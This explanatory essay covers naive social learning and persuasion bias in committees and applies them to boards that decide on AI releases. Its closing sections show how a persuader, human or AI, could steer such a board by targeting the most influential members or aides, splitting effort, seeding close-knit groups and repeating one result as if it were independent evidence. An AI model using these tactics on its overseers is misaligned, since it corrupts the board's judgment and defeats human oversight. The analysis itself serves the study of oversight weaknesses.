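# Steering a group of overseers who learn naively from one another

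## What is naive social learning, and when does it serve a group well?

In naive social learning, members of a group form opinions by combining what others say by a simple rule, such as taking an average, without working out where those opinions came from. Sociologists, statisticians and economists have modelled this behaviour since the 1950s, often to study whole societies. The best-known model comes from *Reaching a Consensus* (DeGroot, 1974), which proposed it for a smaller group of people who must act together as a team or committee.

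Overseers are members of committees or boards that decide whether to approve, limit or stop what an AI system or its developer does. They learn much of what they know from staff, outside experts, the developer and one another. A persuader is anyone, human or AI, who gives such a group information in order to bring about a particular decision (economists say "sender"). Persuaders can try to change what each overseer believes. They can also exploit the way overseers learn from one another, and how well that works depends on the learning rule overseers follow and the mistakes it leads to.

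### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose a board of five must decide whether a developer may release an AI system. The decision depends on how often the system's safeguards would fail under attack, and each member has formed an estimate from private evidence. For example, one has read the developer's test logs and another has spoken to outside testers. The chair puts the failure rate at 10 per cent, and the other four put it at 20, 20, 30 and 30 per cent.

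The Bayesian benchmark is the belief the group would hold if it pooled all this private information correctly and counted each piece once. (Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief given evidence.) If the members' errors are independent, follow the bell curve and lean in neither direction, and nobody knew anything useful beforehand, the benchmark is an average of the estimates weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. If all five estimates are equally precise, the benchmark is the plain average, 22 per cent. If the chair's evidence is four times as precise as anyone else's, her estimate gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8, and the benchmark falls to 17.5 per cent.

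Counting each piece of evidence only once can matter as much as weighing it properly. Suppose the two members at 30 per cent took that figure from the same consultant's report and know nothing else. The board then has only four pieces of evidence, and if they are equally precise, the benchmark is 20 per cent. A member who averages all five figures counts the consultant twice and gets 22 per cent.

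A clerk who collected the five estimates and their sources before the meeting could work out the benchmark in a few minutes. Reaching it through conversation is much harder, because once people start talking, each opinion already mixes in other opinions, and a listener who wants to count every piece of evidence exactly once has to reconstruct who heard what from whom. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, point out that fully rational inference of this kind is conceptually and computationally complex, and that people often do not know the structure of their network. These difficulties are why researchers are interested in simpler rules.

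### The DeGroot rule on a five-member board

Under the DeGroot rule, each member's new opinion is a fixed weighted average of the current opinions of those the member listens to, usually including the member's own. In symbols,

p(t+1) = T p(t).

Here p(t) is the column of opinions after t rounds of discussion, and T is a square table with one row and one column for each member. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that member i puts on member j's current opinion. Each row's entries are never negative and sum to one, and a zero means that member i does not listen to member j. Listening can be one-way, as when a junior member listens to the chair but the chair does not listen back.

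Suppose the chair of the board above puts a weight of 1/2 on her own opinion and 1/8 on each of the other four members' opinions. Each of the others puts 1/2 on the chair's opinion and 1/2 on his own. The chair's row of T is then (1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8), and the row of the member next to her is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). From the estimates already given, opinions move as follows, in per cent.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
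|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| The two members who start at 20 | 20 | 15 | 16.25 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| The two members who start at 30 | 30 | 20 | 18.75 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

The board eventually agrees on 17.5 per cent, although the simple average of its members' first estimates was 22 per cent.

Golub and Jackson (2007) argue in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that opinions converge because, as long as people disagree, someone with the lowest opinion listens to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest listens to someone with a lower one, so the gap between the extremes shrinks over time. Two conditions together guarantee consensus from any starting point. The first is that everyone can reach everyone else by following who listens to whom, possibly through intermediaries. Some groups agree without meeting this condition,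 for instance when all listen to a single person who listens to nobody else, but if two factions ignore each other, each will settle on its own opinion. The second condition is that opinions do not cycle, as they would if two members each adopted what the other last said and so swapped opinions for ever. In a group where everyone can reach everyone else, opinions cannot cycle if at least one member keeps some weight on her own opinion.

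When both conditions hold, the consensus is a weighted sum of the starting opinions:

consensus = w₁p₁(0) + w₂p₂(0) + … + wₙpₙ(0).

Member i's influence weight, wᵢ, is the weight his starting opinion carries in the final consensus. The weights sum to one and solve the equation w = wT. To see why they solve it, suppose the board talks for one round and we treat the resulting opinions as new starting opinions. The discussion still reaches the same consensus, so applying the weights w to the opinions before the round and to those after it must give the same result. This holds for all starting opinions only if w = wT.

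In the equation, a member's influence is the sum of his listeners' influences, each multiplied by the attention that listener pays him. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, notes that sociologists were already using this quantity, called eigenvector centrality, as an index of status before anyone derived it from a model of opinions. He adds that a single very central listener can be enough to give a person a high score.

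On the five-member board, the chair's weight equals half of itself plus half of the other members' combined weight. All the weights sum to one, so hers is 1/2. Each other member's weight equals 1/8 of the chair's plus half of his own, so it is 1/8. The consensus is therefore 10/2 + (20 + 20 + 30 + 30)/8 = 17.5.

Whether that is a good answer depends on how well informed each member is. If the chair's estimate has four times the precision of any colleague's, the naive consensus matches the board's Bayesian benchmark. If all five members are equally well informed, the consensus wastes information. When each member's error has variance v, the plain average of five independent estimates has an error variance of v/5, while the board's consensus has one of 0.3125v. That is about as accurate as a plain average of three independent estimates, so the seating plan loses the equivalent of nearly two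 members' information.

### Persuasion bias

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) builds its account of naive learning on the point that averaging opinions is sensible once. In the first round, each member holds only his own noisy evidence. He hears some colleagues, judges how precise each one's evidence is, and weights each opinion by its share of the total precision. If the errors follow a bell curve and the evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives this same weighted average, provided he judges the precisions correctly.

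Naive learning starts to go wrong in the second round. Members still have reason to listen, because their colleagues have heard from people they haven't. But the opinions now overlap, and a member who applies the same weights again doesn't account for this. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) describes the assumption as an oversimplified picture, in which people act as though every later round were like the first, even though past learning has created redundancies and correlations. As a result, people treat repeated information as if it were new, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call persuasion bias.

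To isolate the effect, suppose instead that all five board members are equally well informed and the chair knows it, so she now puts a weight of 1/5 on each opinion, including her own. The others still split their weight equally between the chair and themselves. Every weight is now correct for the first round, given whom each member can hear. After that round, the chair's estimate is 22 per cent, which matches the benchmark, and the others are at 15, 15, 20 and 20. A rational chair would stop there, since she has already heard every member's opinion, and rational colleagues who knew this would adopt her 22 in the next round.

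A naive chair carries on averaging. Half of each colleague's estimate is now her own original 10 per cent, which they took from her a round earlier, but she counts their estimates as four fresh opinions. Her estimate drops from 22 to 18.4 per cent, and the board eventually settles at about 19.2 per cent. The chair's influence weight is 5/13, or 38 per cent, when her evidence justified 20 per cent. The error comes entirely from repetition, since nobody lied or overrated the chair and no evidence arrived after the first round.

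Correlation neglect, which is closely related to persuasion bias, means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. The member who counted the consultant's report twice made this error before any discussion began. Persuasion bias produces the same kind of double counting over time, as members hear others repeat information they have already counted.

DeMarzo and colleagues mainly concluded that a person's influence on group opinion depends on how well connected he is as well as how accurate he is. In the special case where attention is mutual and each member weights everyone he listens to equally, a member's influence is exactly proportional to the number of people he listens to, regardless of his accuracy. The modified board fits this case if each member counts as listening to himself. The chair then listens to five people and each of the others to two, for a total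 of thirteen, so the chair's share of influence is 5/13.

The errors of position can cancel out, but only by coincidence. Golub and Jackson describe a theorem in the 2003 paper showing that the consensus of a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only under a "knife-edge" restriction on the weights. The original board meets this restriction if the chair's evidence is exactly four times as precise as everyone else's, but not if it is three or five times as precise. The size of the loss depends on the group, and *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* reports that DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel themselves emphasize that the outcome in finite groups can be far from optimal.

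Their paper also shows that when a group discusses many questions at once, members' opinions across all of them come to line up on a single "left-right" scale. Some patterns of disagreement die out within a few rounds, while others persist, typically those that divide clusters of people who seldom listen to one another. If members' listening habits are the same on every issue, the pattern that fades most slowly is eventually the only one still visible, and a member's place in it predicts where he stands on whatever remains in dispute. A board may therefore split into the same two camps on unrelated questions because of who talks to whom.

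### When large groups reach the truth

Golub and Jackson gave reasons to view naive learning more favourably, at least in large groups, though so far it has looked like a poor substitute for pooling the evidence. They considered groups that grow without limit, in which every member starts with an opinion equal to the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. The errors do not get smaller as the group grows. All members then follow the DeGroot rule. Golub and Jackson proved that the final opinions converge to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They call such a group wise.

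By the law of large numbers, independent errors cancel in an average as the group grows, so long as no single error keeps a fixed share of it. If every starting error has variance v, the error of the consensus has variance v multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. Because the weights sum to one, that sum lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself. The consensus error therefore goes to zero if and only if the largest weight does. The weights don't have to be equal or close to what the evidence deserves, so a large group can be quite wrong about whom to trust and still end up close to the truth.

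This fails on a board that keeps the original pattern as it grows, with the chair giving half her attention to the other members and each of them giving half of theirs to her. Golub and Jackson find that the person at the centre of this network keeps the same influence however many people join. With a hundred ordinary members, the chair's weight is still 1/2 and the others have 1/200 each. The consensus is about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates, although 101 people have contributed.

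The same calculation shows that influence depends on the ratio of attention received to attention given, so a chair gains influence by listening less to the members. Suppose that each member puts 1 per cent of their attention on the chair and the chair puts 1 per cent of hers on all of them together. Opinions hardly move from one round to the next, but the chair's influence weight is still 1/2. If each member instead puts 1/2 on her and she puts 1/10 on all of them together, her weight rises to 5/6.

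More generally, a few prominent people are enough to prevent wisdom. A group is prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some fixed share of their attention, directly or through intermediaries. In Golub's version of the theorem, a growing society is wise if and only if it contains no prominent group whose size stays bounded. The attention can be very indirect, as in Golub and Jackson's example of a chain, similar to a reporting line, in which each person listens mostly to the person ahead. If everyone gives 90 per cent of their attention to the person ahead and 10 per cent to the person behind, and the person at the front gives 90 per cent to herself, she ends up with about 8/9 of all the influence. Only one other person listens to her directly, so counting direct listeners would not identify her as influential.

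Ruling out prominent groups by inspection is difficult, so Golub and Jackson also looked for conditions that apply to the network as it stands. They found that balance and dispersion together guarantee wisdom. Balance requires that no small group receive vastly more attention than it gives to the rest. Dispersion requires that small groups pay at least some attention to the wider society and do not talk only among themselves. Neither condition is sufficient alone. The reporting line, for example, has balance but lacks dispersion, and its front member still dominates it.

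How quickly a group agrees doesn't show whether it is right. If everyone listens to everyone equally, a large group agrees at once and is right. If everyone listens only to one person, the group also agrees at once, but on whatever that person first thought. Slow agreement can also be right or wrong. A chair who sees her colleagues converge within one meeting can conclude that the group is cohesive, but not that it is accurate.

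It is doubtful how much of this applies to an oversight board. The theorem concerns a limit, and a board of five or nine members is far from it. On a board of five, the largest influence weight is at least 1/5, so some error remains even under perfect pooling, and what matters is how far the weights are from those the evidence deserves. The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that members' errors are independent and average zero. If one briefing lowers every member's starting estimate by five points, the consensus falls by five points no matter who listens to whom, since the weights sum to one. Everyone also has to keep following the rule. Amir and colleagues show that a single participant who never changes its opinion eventually brings a whole finite network round to that opinion.

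### Averaging opinions and multiplying evidence

A group that averages its members' opinions can give the wrong people too much weight, but its opinions will stay within the range they started in. If a board's members begin with estimates between 10 and 30 per cent, they will finish between 10 and 30 per cent. Another form of naive learning has no such limit. People often convey how sure they are along with what they think, and a listener may multiply several of these beliefs together, treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

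Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan (2018) studied a model of this kind in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*. All members start from a common prior, the belief they would hold without any private evidence. Each member works out the ratio of each colleague's belief to the prior, then multiplies the prior by all these ratios. If the colleagues' evidence is independent, this is exactly the Bayesian way to pool it, so the formula is correct in the first round. In later rounds, members apply the same formula to beliefs that already contain one another's evidence, so they count each repeated signal as a new one.

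Suppose two members of a group are asking whether a system has a serious hidden flaw, and both start at even odds. Each then finds independent evidence that makes a flaw twice as likely as not, so each puts the probability at 67 per cent. Correct pooling multiplies the odds, two times two, to give four to one, or 80 per cent. This benchmark is higher than either member's opinion because two independent findings that agree are stronger evidence than either alone. If the members averaged their opinions instead, they would stay at 67 per cent, which is too cautious.

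After one round of multiplying, both members are at 80 per cent and should stop. If they compare notes and multiply again, the odds become sixteen to one (94 per cent), and after a third round 256 to one (99.6 per cent), though they have learned nothing new since the first round. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan prove that, under mild conditions, beliefs in such a group keep concentrating until all the probability is on a single answer. Well-connected members still have more influence than they should, because their evidence reaches others by more routes and is counted more times. Suppose the question is about a quantity such as a failure rate, beliefs follow a bell curve, and the members knew nothing useful beforehand. The central estimate then stays within the range of the members' own estimates, but the stated margin of error shrinks towards zero. With an informative prior, the central estimate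 can leave that range too. For example, if private evidence has moved two members from a shared prior centred on 10 per cent to beliefs centred on 20 per cent, multiplying takes them both above 20 per cent.

If every member of a board that averages starts at 10 per cent or higher, a persuader who wants to bring the board below 10 needs someone on it to hold a figure below 10. If the board multiplies instead, enough mild claims will move it. Suppose one test result doubles the odds that a system is safe, from even to two to one. If five accurate documents repeat that result in different words, members who take them for five independent findings will double the odds five times, to 32 to one. The board is then 97 per cent sure that the system is safe, when the evidence supports only 67 per cent.

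## Do people in groups really learn this way?

Economists have tested whether people learn naively from one another by setting up small groups and tracking exactly what evidence each person has and who can hear whom. They compare people's guesses with those a naive learner and a careful learner would make in the same position. Many participants count the same information more than once when it is repeated, but others partly or fully correct for the repetition.

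### How many people are naive?

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, asked people in groups of seven to guess which of two bags the researchers had picked at random. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held five blue and two yellow. Each participant received a single private clue at the start, which pointed to the right bag with probability 5/7. Everyone then guessed, saw the guesses of their contacts in the network, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants had a map of the whole network and a record of their contacts' earlier guesses, so poor memory can't explain their mistakes.

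Players in this game must guess one bag or the other, so they can't report an average. The DeGroot rule therefore becomes majority voting, in which a naive learner adopts the most common guess from the last round among her contacts and herself. A Bayesian learner uses each guess to infer what she can about the clues behind it, allowing for the chance that some of the others are naive.

Naive and Bayesian learners behave most differently in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more contacts inside the set than outside it. Suppose three committee members all talk to each other, and each also talks to one outsider. If all three ever settle on the same wrong answer, each counts three votes for it, including her own, and at most one against, so naive members will never change their minds. A Bayesian in the same position would realise that her two colleagues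 are partly echoing each other, and that an outsider who keeps disagreeing may have heard something they haven't.

The researchers ran the game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 undergraduates at a highly ranked university in Mexico City in 2017. They looked at cases where a clan had agreed on a wrong guess that a group of Bayesians would have changed. The Indian clans kept the wrong guess in 94.6 per cent of 74 cases, and the Mexican clans in 30.3 per cent of 33 cases.

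They also looked at how people treat a contact when they can already hear everyone he hears. In that position, you learn his private clue from his first guess and nothing new from his later ones, so a Bayesian would ignore his later changes of mind. The villagers reacted to these changes in 93.1 per cent of cases and the students in 61.4 per cent, so persuasion bias appears in both samples but is much more common among the villagers.

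Chandrasekhar and colleagues fitted a model to the full sequences of guesses and estimated that 90 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students were naive. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the true share among the students could plausibly lie between about 14 and 86 per cent. The gap between the two estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of statistical significance by the usual test. The evidence from the clans is stronger, since that gap is more than four times its standard error. The model also classes everyone as either naive or not and treats all remaining differences as random mistakes, so it can't represent people who correct for repetition a little.

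Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected the paper's claim that a Bayesian in a group of Bayesians should always copy a contact who hears everyone she hears and others too. They showed that copying such a contact is right less often than the paper claimed, because the copier gets the information a round late and may have another contact who brings it sooner. They add that the correction changes the advice for only one position in the three networks used, and that the experimental results and estimates still stand.

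It isn't clear why the samples differ so much. The students had far more schooling, but they also lived in a city in another country and played six years later. If the share of naive learners on expert boards is closer to the students' 50 per cent, the danger from clans is much smaller. A working group of three picked at random would contain only naive learners 73 per cent of the time at the villagers' rate and 12.5 per cent at the students' rate.

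How much people tell one another also matters. Golub and Jackson's result, that large groups can reach the truth by naive averaging, assumes that members exchange exact estimates. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that if members exchange only yes-or-no guesses, some can stay wrong for ever, however large the group, if small clans stay common and some members are naive. In their simulations of naive majority voting on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, where first guesses were right 60 per cent of the time, on average between a fifth and a quarter of households got stuck on the wrong answer. A chair who asks for a show of hands before anyone has given a figure exposes her board to the same risk.

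### Who ends up with influence?

Persuasion bias also makes a more exact prediction, which is the weight of each member's influence. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) tested these weights on 144 students in Barcelona in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*. The students worked in groups of four, and each received a private estimate of a hidden number, with an error drawn from a bell curve. Over sixteen rounds, they entered guesses and saw the guesses of the members they listened to. They earned more for guesses closer to the hidden number, and they could see a diagram of the network throughout.

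Some of the groups sat in a circle, with each member listening to the two next to him. Correct pooling and persuasion bias both predict a weight of 25 per cent for everyone in this arrangement. The estimated weights were between 19 and 29 per cent and did not differ significantly from equal weights. Other groups had a lopsided network, for which persuasion bias predicts weights of 38, 7, 19 and 36 per cent. The estimates were 36, 7, 22 and 34 per cent, and a statistical test rejected equal weights but not the predicted ones.

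The groups did not behave exactly as the model predicts. Members' guesses moved closer together, but no group finished a problem with four identical guesses. The estimated weights therefore describe the average guess over the last eight rounds, by which time most of the convergence had happened, rather than a true consensus.

Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, reached a different conclusion from a similar experiment. They found that people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by being heard by many. To explain this, they proposed that people give more weight to a colleague who has more sources. This rule is less naive than plain averaging because people who follow it use the structure of the network to judge who is likely to be well informed.

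When Brandts and colleagues learned of this result, they ran new sessions on the same network with 76 students in Valencia. In this network, member 1 listens only to member 4, member 2 only to member 1, member 3 to members 1 and 2, and member 4 to members 1 and 3. The table gives each member's influence weight in per cent. The third row shows the influence weights that would result if people weighted each person, themselves included, exactly in proportion to the number of colleagues that person listens to.

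| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pooling | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Persuasion bias (equal weights) | 42 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Weights by number of sources | 29 | 13 | 26 | 32 |
| Estimate by Corazzini and colleagues | 27 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| Estimate by Brandts and colleagues | 46 | 3 | 21 | 29 |

The rules differ most in how much influence they give member 1, who has the largest audience and only one source. People who average what they hear give her 42 per cent of the influence. People who consider how well informed she is likely to be give her much less. The students in Valencia treated her as persuasion bias predicts, but those in the earlier experiment did not.

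Brandts and colleagues suggest that their own task may have been harder. Their students did not know how noisy the private estimates were, and a student who reasoned perfectly could still earn nothing if the estimates happened to be poor. The students may therefore have tried less hard and fallen back on simple averaging. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test it.

Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, tested whether listening to more people makes a person more influential. They point out that the 2012 experiment could not show this, because the members who listened to more people also differed in how many people heard them. In their four-person network, two members were each heard by two people, but one listened to two colleagues and the other to one. Under persuasion bias, both would have a weight of 32 per cent.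 Among 96 students in Milan, the member with two sources had a weight of 29 per cent and the member with one source had 22 per cent. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, so at least some people do consider where their colleagues get their information.

The full set of weights in Milan was 27, 29, 21 and 22 per cent. These figures are closer to the correct 25 per cent each than to the predictions of either naive rule. But the conditions were favourable. Participants only had to average the four private numbers, they had an on-screen calculator and a list of every guess they had seen, and their instructions told them to average whatever numbers they knew for certain. A careful group could have found the exact answer by the fourth round, but after eight rounds only 24 per cent of participants had it.

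Giving extra weight to colleagues with many sources can make a group less accurate. On the earlier board of five equally well-informed members, averaging with equal weights gave the chair 38 per cent of the influence instead of 20. If members instead weight each person by the number of colleagues that person listens to, which is four for the chair and one for everyone else, her share rises to 8/13, or 62 per cent. She has heard more than her colleagues have, but they count the same information repeatedly. Battiston and Stanca prove that this rule always lowers accuracy in the long run when each member has as many listeners as sources but some members have more contacts than others. When some members' numbers of listeners and sources differ, a little extra weight of this kind can help.

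### When people correct for repetition

To avoid double counting, a person has to notice that two reports overlap and then work out how much. Both steps quickly get harder as the network grows, which may be why a very small group can do well. Chandrasekhar and colleagues mention an experiment, published by Choi, Gale and Kariv in 2005, in which people in networks of three made guesses consistent with Bayesian learning.

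In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (2020), Grimm and Mengel concluded that people discount what they hear from contacts whose information overlaps, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. Their participants also guessed repeatedly which of two answers was right, but the researchers varied how much each group knew about its own network. This information changed the share of correct guesses, which should not happen if everyone is naive, because naive learners don't use knowledge of the network's structure. The naive rule still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian one.

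*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested how individuals handle overlapping reports, with no group involved. Participants estimated a number from the figures of four independent, equally reliable computers. They saw the first computer's figure directly. For each of the other three, an intermediary reported the average of that computer's figure and the first computer's. The instructions explained all of this.

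Suppose the first computer gives 10 and the others each give 30. The correct estimate is the average of the four figures, 25. The participant sees 10 from the first computer and 20 from each intermediary. If she averages those reports, she gets 17.5, because the first computer's figure enters the calculation four times and carries 5/8 of the weight instead of 1/4. She can recover the three figures of 30 by doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting 10.

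Many participants averaged the reports without correcting for their overlap, or corrected for it only in part. Enke and Zimmermann found that most had the mathematical skill to do better, and that the main obstacle was noticing the overlap and thinking it through in a moderately complex setting. When the experimenters drew attention to the independent figures behind the reports, participants' beliefs improved greatly. This is encouraging for boards because it suggests that capable people fail mainly because nothing prompts them to look for overlap. But these participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped, whereas a board member who reads four reports on a system's safety usually has to find out for herself whether they rest on the same test.

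### Does discussion make a group more accurate?

Discussion may bring members closer to the truth even if they count some evidence twice. Becker, Brackbill and Centola studied this in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), with 1,360 people who answered estimation questions online in groups of forty. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others everyone saw the guesses of one central person. Participants first answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing those of their contacts.

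When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate as people exchanged guesses. If they had all also given their own opinions the same weight, the average would not have changed. It improved because people whose first guesses were closer to the truth tended to revise them less. As in the DeGroot model, people who revise least have the most influence on the group's final estimate, so the better informed had more influence without anyone having to identify them.

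In the centralised groups, the average belief moved towards that of the person at the centre. The group improved when that person's belief lay in the direction of the truth and got worse when it did not. Overall, these groups were more likely to increase their error. This supports Golub and Jackson's theoretical warning about prominent members, but the groups had forty people, so we can't infer how large the effect would be on a board of seven.

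Both kinds of group exchanged only numbers. Members of a real committee also exchange reasons and facts, which should help, because a listener who knows the facts behind an opinion can count each fact only once. Psychologists have used a task called the hidden profile to study whether committees do this. The researchers give some facts to every member and divide the rest among them, so that the shared facts favour one option but all the facts together favour another. No member can work out the right answer alone, but the group can if members tell each other what they know.

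For example, suppose a board of five is deciding whether to let a developer release an AI system. All five members know the same four facts in favour of release, and each also knows one fact against it that nobody else knows. If the facts are equally important, each member has four reasons to approve and one to refuse, but the board as a whole has four reasons to approve and five to refuse. Averaging their opinions can't help, because every member leans towards release and so the average does too.

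Stasser and Titus introduced the task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, most groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be best. When the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of his strengths, few groups chose him, even though each group still had all the facts between them. The discussions mostly supported the preferences members already had.

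One reason is that shared facts have more chances to come up. If each of five members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all five has an 83 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. So even if no member is biased or careless, the board in the example would probably hear three or four of its reasons to approve and only one or two of its reasons to refuse.

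*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone knew everything. They also mentioned far more of their shared information than of their unshared information. Groups that brought out a larger part of their unshared information made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or communicated through computers made no difference.

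Persuasion bias and the hidden profile are separate problems, but on a board each can make the other worse. Facts that everyone knows are likely to come up first and be repeated, and naive listeners treat each repetition as further support. A fact known to only one member may never come up, and then the other members can't use it, however carefully they learn from one another.

### From paid volunteers to expert boards

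Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, villagers and people recruited online. Few studies look at professionals, and even fewer look at real committees at work. *Diagnosing Groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996) came fairly close. In it, hospital teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student diagnosed invented cases, and each member knew some facts about the patient that the others did not. The teams were more likely to discuss facts that all three knew, and they raised those facts earlier. The residents, who led the teams, became more likely to repeat unshared facts as the discussion went on. Medical training did not remove the bias toward shared facts, but a leader who kept returning to unshared ones could partly counteract it.

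An oversight board is also small, and its members work together for years, so they may learn which colleagues rely on the same staff briefing and which do their own reading. But practice alone does not seem to guarantee this. Brandts and colleagues kept their groups together for four problems and revealed the hidden number after each one, yet saw little sign that the groups converged better with experience. A board usually gets much worse feedback. It may wait years to find out whether an approval was a mistake, and may never learn what would have happened if it had refused.

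Boards also have to justify their decisions to others. Participants in the network experiments earned money for accurate guesses but didn't have to defend their reasoning, so the results can't show whether accountability makes members more careful about sources. It might if the board has to publish the evidence it relied on, but if it has to publish only its decision, members have more reason to agree with one another than to trace where a figure came from.

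The most important difference is probably that board members can ask each other questions. In the network experiments, a participant could pass on a guess but could not explain where it came from. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a field experiment by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl that considered the more realistic possibility that people "tag" information by saying who it originally came from, and that listeners use the tags to avoid some of the double counting. Board members can do this by asking a colleague for the source of a figure. The medical teams and the hidden-profile groups could also ask such questions, but they still left much of what they knew unsaid.

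In all of these experiments, participants did best by finding the right answer, and none had anything to gain from misleading the rest. But when a board hears from a developer seeking approval, overlaps between the reports it receives may be deliberate and carefully hidden. Laboratory estimates of double counting could therefore be too low for such a board, even if its members are more careful than the average student.

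## Which members does a persuader gain most by convincing?

A developer that wants a board's approval may have time to brief only one or two members before the meeting. Changing the opinions of a few chosen members and letting discussion spread the change to the rest is called seeding. On a board that follows the DeGroot rule, the influence weights measure how much a change in each member's opinion will shift the board's final opinion.

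If a persuader moves member i's starting opinion by d points and nobody else's changes, only one term changes in the weighted sum that gives the consensus, so

change in consensus = wᵢ × d.

On the original five-member board, the chair's weight is 1/2 and each other member's is 1/8. Lowering the chair's estimate by 8 points therefore lowers the consensus by 4 points, from 17.5 to 13.5 per cent, while the same change to any other member's estimate lowers it by 1 point.

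The effects of several changes add up. Suppose the board will approve a release if its consensus is 15 per cent or lower, so the persuader must lower it by 2.5 points. The persuader could do this by lowering the chair's estimate by 5 points, all four of the other estimates by 5 points each, or just one of those four by 20.

The choice of target matters most when influence is very unequal. In the first network that Brandts and colleagues tested, persuading the most influential member would have shifted the group about five times as far as persuading the least influential one. Influence was much more equal in Battiston and Stanca's experiment, so a persuader would have lost little by picking a target at random.

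### Influence and cost

The chair may also be the hardest member to move, perhaps because she has staff who check what people tell her. Suppose the persuader needs cᵢ units of effort, measured in money, time or risk of exposure, to move member i by one point. Each unit of effort then moves the consensus by wᵢ/cᵢ, so the best target is the member with the highest ratio of influence to effort. The chair has four times the influence of any colleague, so she is the best target only if moving her takes less than four times as much effort as moving any colleague.

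Members with strong evidence of their own are harder to persuade, and those who already agree with the persuader can't shift much further. Suppose the persuader can show one member a report claiming that the safeguards never fail. Every member would treat the report as being as precise as an ordinary member's evidence, which is a quarter as precise as the chair's. The report would lower the chair's estimate from 10 to 8 per cent and the consensus by 1 point. It would lower an ordinary member's estimate from 20 to 10 per cent and the consensus by 1.25 points, or from 30 to 15 per cent and the consensus by almost 1.9 points. The persuader would therefore gain most by showing it to one of the two most sceptical members.

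If each extra point takes more effort than the last, a persuader should spread the effort across members. Suppose that moving any member by d points takes d² units of effort. Lowering the consensus by 2.5 points through the chair alone means moving him 5 points, which takes 25 units. The plan that takes the least effort lowers the chair by 4 points and each of the others by 1, for a total of 20 units. When the same effort formula applies to every member, the plan that takes the least effort moves each one in proportion to his influence weight.

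### Influential listeners and early votes

A persuader can also start with someone outside the board, such as an aide whom members consult before the meeting. Suppose the chair gives one aide's opinion a quarter of the weight in her starting estimate. Moving that aide by 8 points moves the chair by 2 and the consensus by 1. A second aide's opinion gets the same weight from each of three ordinary members. Moving the second aide by 8 points moves each of those members by 2, but the consensus by only 0.75. The first aide has more influence on the consensus, despite having only one listener, because the chair passes on what she hears to everyone.

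However, influence weights describe where discussion ends, and a board may vote long before that. Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*, simulated populations of 100 to 1,000 people in which about a tenth were persuaders who never changed their own opinion. Some persuaders put most effort into the people who listened to them most, and others into the people with the most influence on everyone else. Targeting the people who listened most worked better in the early rounds. By the hundredth round, targeting influential people worked better, but only in networks where a few people had many contacts and most had few.

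That long-run advantage was only about a thousandth of a point on a scale from −1 to 1, because by then the persuaders had won over nearly everyone whichever method they used. For a board that meets once and then votes, the early rounds are more relevant. Franke and van Rooij also found that persuaders on the same side do better if they divide up the targets, because in their model persuaders who work on the same person compete for that person's attention.

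### When members wait for others to move

Under averaging, a member changes his opinion a little whenever someone he listens to does. When the choice is yes or no, he may instead support a release only after enough of his colleagues have done so. Researchers call this threshold adoption, and it changes which members are worth convincing.

Suppose ten people sit at a round table. Each listens to the two nearest people on each side, supports a release once two of those four do, and never withdraws support. A persuader can convince two people beforehand. If the two sit next to each other, the person on each side of the pair hears two supporters and joins them. The next person along on each side then does the same, and after four rounds all ten support the release. If the two sit opposite each other, nobody else hears more than one supporter, so support never spreads.

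If everyone averaged opinions, putting equal weight on himself and each of his four neighbours, every influence weight would be 1/10, and the persuader would gain the same from convincing any two people, wherever they sat. Under thresholds, the value of convincing one person depends on who else the persuader has convinced, so the best people to convince first may sit close together.

The majority voting in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiments is a threshold rule of this kind, except that people can also change back. Once a persuader convinces every member of a clan, its naive members will keep one another convinced whatever outsiders say. If a board decides by repeated shows of hands, a close-knit working group may therefore be a better target than a well-connected chair.

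### Persuaders with opposing aims

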